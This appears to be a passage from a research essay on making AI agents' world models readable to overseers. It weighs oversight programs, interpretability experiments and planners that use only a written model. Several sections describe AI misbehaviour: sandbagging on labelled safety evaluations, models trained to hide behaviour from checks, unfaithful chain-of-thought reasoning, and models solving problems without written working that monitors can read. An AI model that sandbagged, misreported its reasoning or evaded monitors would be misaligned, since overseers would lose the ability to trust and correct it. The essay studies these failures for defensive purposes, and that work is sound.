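We group the possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

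The bound concerns hidden goals and doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data. A predictor without hidden goals could still approve the three-minute plan if it had no evidence of the second inlet.

Most of this design has not been built. The step that turns ordinary text into labelled statements, for example, has a list of requirements but no algorithm. *PyINE*, by St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues, describes a testbed for overseers built by LawZero, where Bengio and several of the other researchers work. The testbed, which is not itself a Scientist AI, uses Python programs to create AI models with known behavioral flaws and then measures how well overseers do.

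### Where would the readable model come from?

Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) and Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation* (2021) would let people judge which hypothesis to trust. An AI would search for a written hypothesis z with the highest score on

log(how plausible people find z) + sum of log(probability people give each correct answer after reading z)

The sum runs over the training examples. People would then use the winning hypothesis to answer new questions, and a neural network would learn to imitate their answers.

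Suppose operators have shut the tank's valve only on Tuesdays. "The pressure rises when the valve is shut" and "the pressure rises on Tuesdays" fit the record equally well. People would find the first hypothesis more plausible, so the AI would predict a rise if the valve were shut on a Wednesday. The aim is for the AI to generalize in ways that people would endorse. But it would also inherit their mistakes. If everyone has forgotten the second inlet, the hypothesis it chooses may omit that inlet too.

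A hypothesis that predicts as well as a large network might be far too long for anyone to read. The usual reply is that AI assistants could help people evaluate it piece by piece, but this requires people to trust the assistants and the hypothesis to divide into pieces that make sense separately. Both posts describe a method, but neither presents a working system.

*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) aims, more ambitiously, to produce a powerful symbolic world model with no agent attached. The method would search for the shortest description of a large dataset in a language people can read, such as Python. Ruthenis argues that the result wouldn't contain a large neural network, because every weight would add to the description's length. It should instead have levels, like molecules, cells and organs, each fairly simple to someone who understands the ones before. Ruthenis's evidence is that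 people already understand the world this way. That is encouraging, but people's understanding of most things is much less precise than the model Ruthenis wants.

The work is at an early stage. Ruthenis thinks the theory of how to learn a single abstraction is well developed. The theory of recognizing the same abstraction in different data isn't yet formal, and there are only preliminary ideas for dividing raw data into suitable sets. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole project is three to five years.

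A researcher who works on writing programs automatically commented that the plan seems to need a revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that a new approach can make a hard problem much easier, just as cars let people travel at 120 km/h without breeding faster horses. But Ruthenis offered to share the specific reasons for optimism only in private, so the objection remains largely unanswered in public. Some of the secrecy is deliberate, because a method for building powerful world models could also make dangerous agents more capable.

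Another commenter pointed out that people and other agents shape much of the world, so an accurate model has to simulate them. A simulated agent might then try to influence whoever runs the model. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the training data and modeling only something like biology or physics. This would work for the tank but would rule out modeling the company that owns it.

### A program that tests the agent

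An overseer may worry more about the agent than about the tank. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) proposes treating the AI model under oversight as the "world". The actions are prompting the model, retraining it or altering its internal activations, and the observations are its outputs and activations. Each question an overseer might ask then becomes a short Python program.

One such question is when a model sandbags, or deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The program has a language model write 20 tasks of a given kind, then gives each task to the model under oversight twice, once with and once without a label marking it as a safety evaluation. Another language model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the label lowers the average by more than 1.5 points. A similar program could test whether the agent in charge of the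 tank forecasts lower pressures when it expects an overseer to read the forecasts.

Transluce wants to train an "oversight assistant" to predict which inputs will produce a given result, for example which kinds of task a model will sandbag on. It plans to write roughly 100,000 programs and run each on about 10,000 inputs, which gives a billion training examples. The assistant would be a large neural network, but anyone could check its predictions by running the program on the inputs it suggests.

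The weak point is translating the question into a program. If the rating model judges skill poorly, the program can measure the ratings correctly and still give the wrong answer about sandbagging. This can happen even if, as Transluce argues, the training data can never be wrong because they come from running the code. Transluce responds by having people rate how well the programs capture their questions and letting them examine the underlying data.

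A comment on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, which concerns the same agenda, raises two questions: how to train overseers for behavior that is hard to verify, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers, and how well such methods work under optimization. A model trained to pass these checks might learn to hide its behavior from them. Transluce plans a later training stage for rare behaviors, but that stage relies on rewards that code can verify, so it doesn't solve the problem of hard-to-verify behavior.

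The proposal describes five stages of experiments and the results that would justify moving from each stage to the next. It reports no training results yet, and the sample session with the assistant is invented.

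## Would people understand the model, and would the agent act on it?

People may not understand a simple world model well enough to correct it, and an agent may not act on it. In experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a simple formula were better at predicting its output but often worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. Language models that write out their reasoning often omit things that influenced their answers, so an agent could also keep a simple world model but base its decisions on something else. Engineers can make the agent plan only from the world model, but then it can't use any other knowledge it has.

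### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on what people gain from seeing inside a model. Members of the public, paid $1 to $2.50 each, estimated the sale prices of apartments with a formula's help. In its simpler version, the formula was

price = constant + $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet)

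A longer version used eight features, including the distance to the subway, but gave the same rounded predictions as the shorter one for nearly every apartment. Some people saw the numbers in the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Any difference in people's estimates therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the formula.

In the first two experiments, people also guessed what the formula would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following them would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people with a formula did better than people without one, and the formula alone did better than either group.

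To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. At New York prices, the formula values it at $700,000 more than a one-bathroom apartment of the same size, which is far too much. In the first two experiments, people who could see how much the formula added per bathroom stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't.

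| Experiment | People | What was different | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with a visible formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse with a visible formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the formula | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the formula's output | Worse with a visible formula |
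| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. The last two experiments fit this explanation, because the disadvantage disappeared when people had already looked at the apartment for themselves or a message drew attention to it. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight terms of the longer formula also did worst at predicting its output and at estimating ordinary prices.

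This is good evidence that showing people a model doesn't by itself make them better at catching its errors. It is weaker evidence about professional oversight, since the participants weren't engineers, nobody asked them to look for faults, and the experiments used only one kind of formula. The researchers themselves found the fault by reading how much the formula added for each bathroom, and they designed the apartment to exploit it. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

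So a readable model seems to help people who are looking for its weaknesses more than people who use it for routine decisions. An engineer could audit an agent's world model in advance, and software could then check each plan against the limits and flag unusual cases. When a person has to judge a plan, writing down their own forecast before seeing the agent's would probably help. But even the longer apartment formula had only eight features, whereas PoE-World's model of an Atari game ran to more than 4,000 lines of code.

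### Does "pressure" mean pressure?

People read a model largely through the names in it. Without its names, the rule that the gas tank's pressure rises by 0.5 bar for every minute the valve is shut becomes

q afterwards = q now + 0.5 × m

Changing the names of a model's variables doesn't change its predictions. Some alignment researchers conclude that models built from logic or probability are no more interpretable than neural networks. In their view, interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond to in the world. Someone still has to check whether a variable called "tree" really tracks trees, just as they would for a neuron that seems to respond to trees. They add that a familiar name can give people false confidence, while a network at least looks opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) also questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable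 and deep networks aren't.

The argument is right about names, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally hard to understand, because an explicit model often has far fewer parts to check. Anyone with a gauge and a clock can test in a few minutes what q and m stand for, which nobody could do for a million weights. This advantage shrinks as models grow, since an explicit model with a trillion unnamed parts is unreadable even if the equivalent network has a thousand times as many.

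With an explicit probability model, researchers also know from the start how it calculates its answers. If they found that a neural network used a standard method of probabilistic inference, they would count that as major progress, even if they still didn't know what most of its variables meant.

Another reply is that people already work with very large explicit models, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Probably nobody understands every line of these models, but their users can find the relevant part, change it and see what happens.

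These examples show that a large model can still be usable. But people wrote those simulators piece by piece and named the parts as they went, so the examples don't show that a model learned by an agent would be usable too. If software learned a billion variables from data, nobody would have time to name them all. A language model could name them, but it could get the names wrong. Even in ordinary programs, variables sometimes stop matching their names, which is a common source of bugs.

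### Better predictions, unfamiliar concepts

A name can also become wrong as the model improves. Suppose the agent notices that warming the tank raises the pressure even though no gas is added. To track the amount of gas instead, it changes its program so that the variable called "pressure" holds the pressure the gas would have at 20 °C.

One day the gas is at 40 °C, and the agent proposes a plan that ends with this variable at 7.6. If we measure pressure from a vacuum, the real pressure is

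7.6 × (273 + 40) ÷ (273 + 20) ≈ 8.1 bar

An overseer who compares 7.6 with the limit of 8 will approve a plan that breaks the limit. The agent hasn't hidden anything, and its new variable is sensible. The program would also pass replay verification if it converts the variable back before comparing it with the gauge.

Some researchers expect this problem to grow as agents become more capable, because people may not have words for the concepts that predict best. The Othello network's division of squares into "mine" and "yours" is a mild example. Researchers understood it easily once they found it, but other concepts might take years of study.

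A model is most likely to use concepts unfamiliar to people when it only has to be useful to the agent. Rodionov explains that the game-playing system MuZero learns the predictions it needs for planning without learning to reconstruct everything it observes. Its internal state therefore doesn't need to contain anything a person would recognise from the screen.

Requiring familiar concepts could make the agent worse. For example, a rule about keys and doors is easy to read but doesn't help in a game that works differently. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3. In some, the agent wrongly applied an idea from a game it already knew.

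A written model that covered everything a general agent knows might run to terabytes of text, and answering a single question might involve more steps than anyone could read. But an overseer may rarely need to read it all, because software can trace which lines of a program affected a given forecast. For the tank, there would be only a few. Whether this works for a company or a city depends on how far the model can be divided into parts that people can examine separately.

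For the tank, the overseer can address the drift simply by stating the limit as a gauge reading and requiring the model to forecast that reading, whatever variables it uses internally. Any change in the meaning of "pressure" would then either be harmless or show up as a wrong forecast. But no instrument measures customer loyalty or harm to the public, so a change in the meaning of those terms would be much harder to notice.

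### What written reasoning leaves out

Even if the overseer understands the world model perfectly, the agent may not be using it. The closest case researchers have measured is chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the language model reached the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a suggestion that the user prefers one of the answers. If a hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family mattered more than its size.

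By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. This is a bad sign for world models, because a model written for an overseer is probably more like the final answer than the reasoning. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

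Because hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used pairs of ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no nearly every time, and in one response it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those responses argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

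The model had the right fact but didn't apply it consistently. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs that part of a model's bias towards yes or no is present inside it before it starts to reason, so some of the reasoning may justify an answer that was already likely. They haven't ruled out that the wording changes which facts the model recalls.

The least consistent model contradicted itself in this way on about 13% of 4,834 pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which reason at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. The stated reasoning of the best models of early 2025 was therefore fairly consistent on ordinary questions.

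More recent evidence is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

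One of those properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers found that models that are better at predicting text also tend to reason better without written steps, and that later training can give models more control over what they write. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

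### From stated reasoning to a stated world model

These results only partly apply to explicit world models. A chain of thought is supposed to show how a language model reached its answer, while a world model describes the world. We can therefore find errors in a world model by comparing its predictions with what happens, whatever the agent was thinking when it wrote the model. But even if the predictions are correct, that doesn't show that the agent used the world model to choose its actions.

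In one respect, a world model is less closely tied to an agent's actions than a chain of thought is to a language model's answer. A language model processes its chain of thought as it produces the answer, but an agent may never reopen a file it wrote an hour ago. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public ARC-AGI-3 game without having to maintain a program. An agent that strong could maintain a program because its instructions require one, and still choose its moves without using it.

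An overseer can test whether the agent acts on the model by altering the model, much as researchers edited the board inside the Othello network. In the tank example, the overseer could run the agent in a simulation and change the model's rate of pressure rise from 0.5 to 1 bar per minute. According to the altered model, the valve could stay shut for at most (8 − 6) ÷ 1 = 2 minutes from 6 bar, instead of 4. If the agent still proposes three minutes, it is probably not using the model to decide.

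Failing the test wouldn't prove bad intent. The agent may remember that the true rate is 0.5 and reasonably distrust the altered file. Passing is also limited evidence, because the agent might use the model for the plans tested but not for others.

### A planner that sees only the model

A more thorough remedy takes the choice of plan away from the language model. The language model writes the world model, and ordinary planning software makes the decision:

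chosen plan = the plan with the best simulated outcome, among those that stay within the limits

The overseer can read the limits and the formula that scores the outcomes. The software's only information about the tank is in the world model, so it can't act on an assumption about the tank that isn't there. WorldCoder works roughly like this. Rodionov describes a related system, LLM+P, in which people write a list of possible actions, with their conditions and effects, in a formal language. A language model translates the starting situation and the goal into the same language, and a standard planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

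Young mentions a similar method for answering questions, in which a language model turns the question into a program and the computer runs it, so the answer is guaranteed to follow from the program. This doesn't extend to open-ended questions that are too hard to translate. A neural network also still does the translation. If it describes a tank at 6 bar as being at 5, the planner will make a plan for 5 bar.

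Weaker versions let the language model choose what to do and use the world model as a check. The Kepler harness for ARC-AGI-3 cancels the rest of a plan when a prediction fails. Rodionov's agent had a program in its workspace that did much the same, but the agent's instructions never mentioned the program. Such checks can show that a world model is wrong, but not why the agent chose the plan.

A restricted planner's main disadvantage is that it can't use knowledge nobody has written down. Suppose a technician reports a hissing noise near an old pipe. A language model might identify a second inlet as a possible cause, but the planner can't use that possibility until the world model has a variable for it. Engineers could let the language model interrupt a plan and open the valve, but not choose a different plan. That would recover some of the lost caution, provided opening the valve is always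 safe.

The restriction also makes planning slower. Planning for the tank is easy because ten decisions to open or shut the valve give only 1,024 possible plans, but an agent with 20 possible actions at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion. WorldCoder had this problem on the larger Sokoban levels.

The obvious shortcut is to have a neural network suggest, say, 50 promising plans and let the planner pick the best of them. We can measure how much of the choice this hands back to the network. Picking one plan out of 10 trillion takes about 43 bits of information:

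log₂(20¹⁰) ≈ 43.2

Picking one plan out of 50 takes only 5.6 bits, so the network supplies the other 37.6. The planner still checks all 50 plans against the pressure limit, so that safeguard remains. But the world model no longer explains most of why the agent follows this plan rather than another. Training a fast network to imitate the planner would save even more time, but the decisions would then come from a network that nobody can read.
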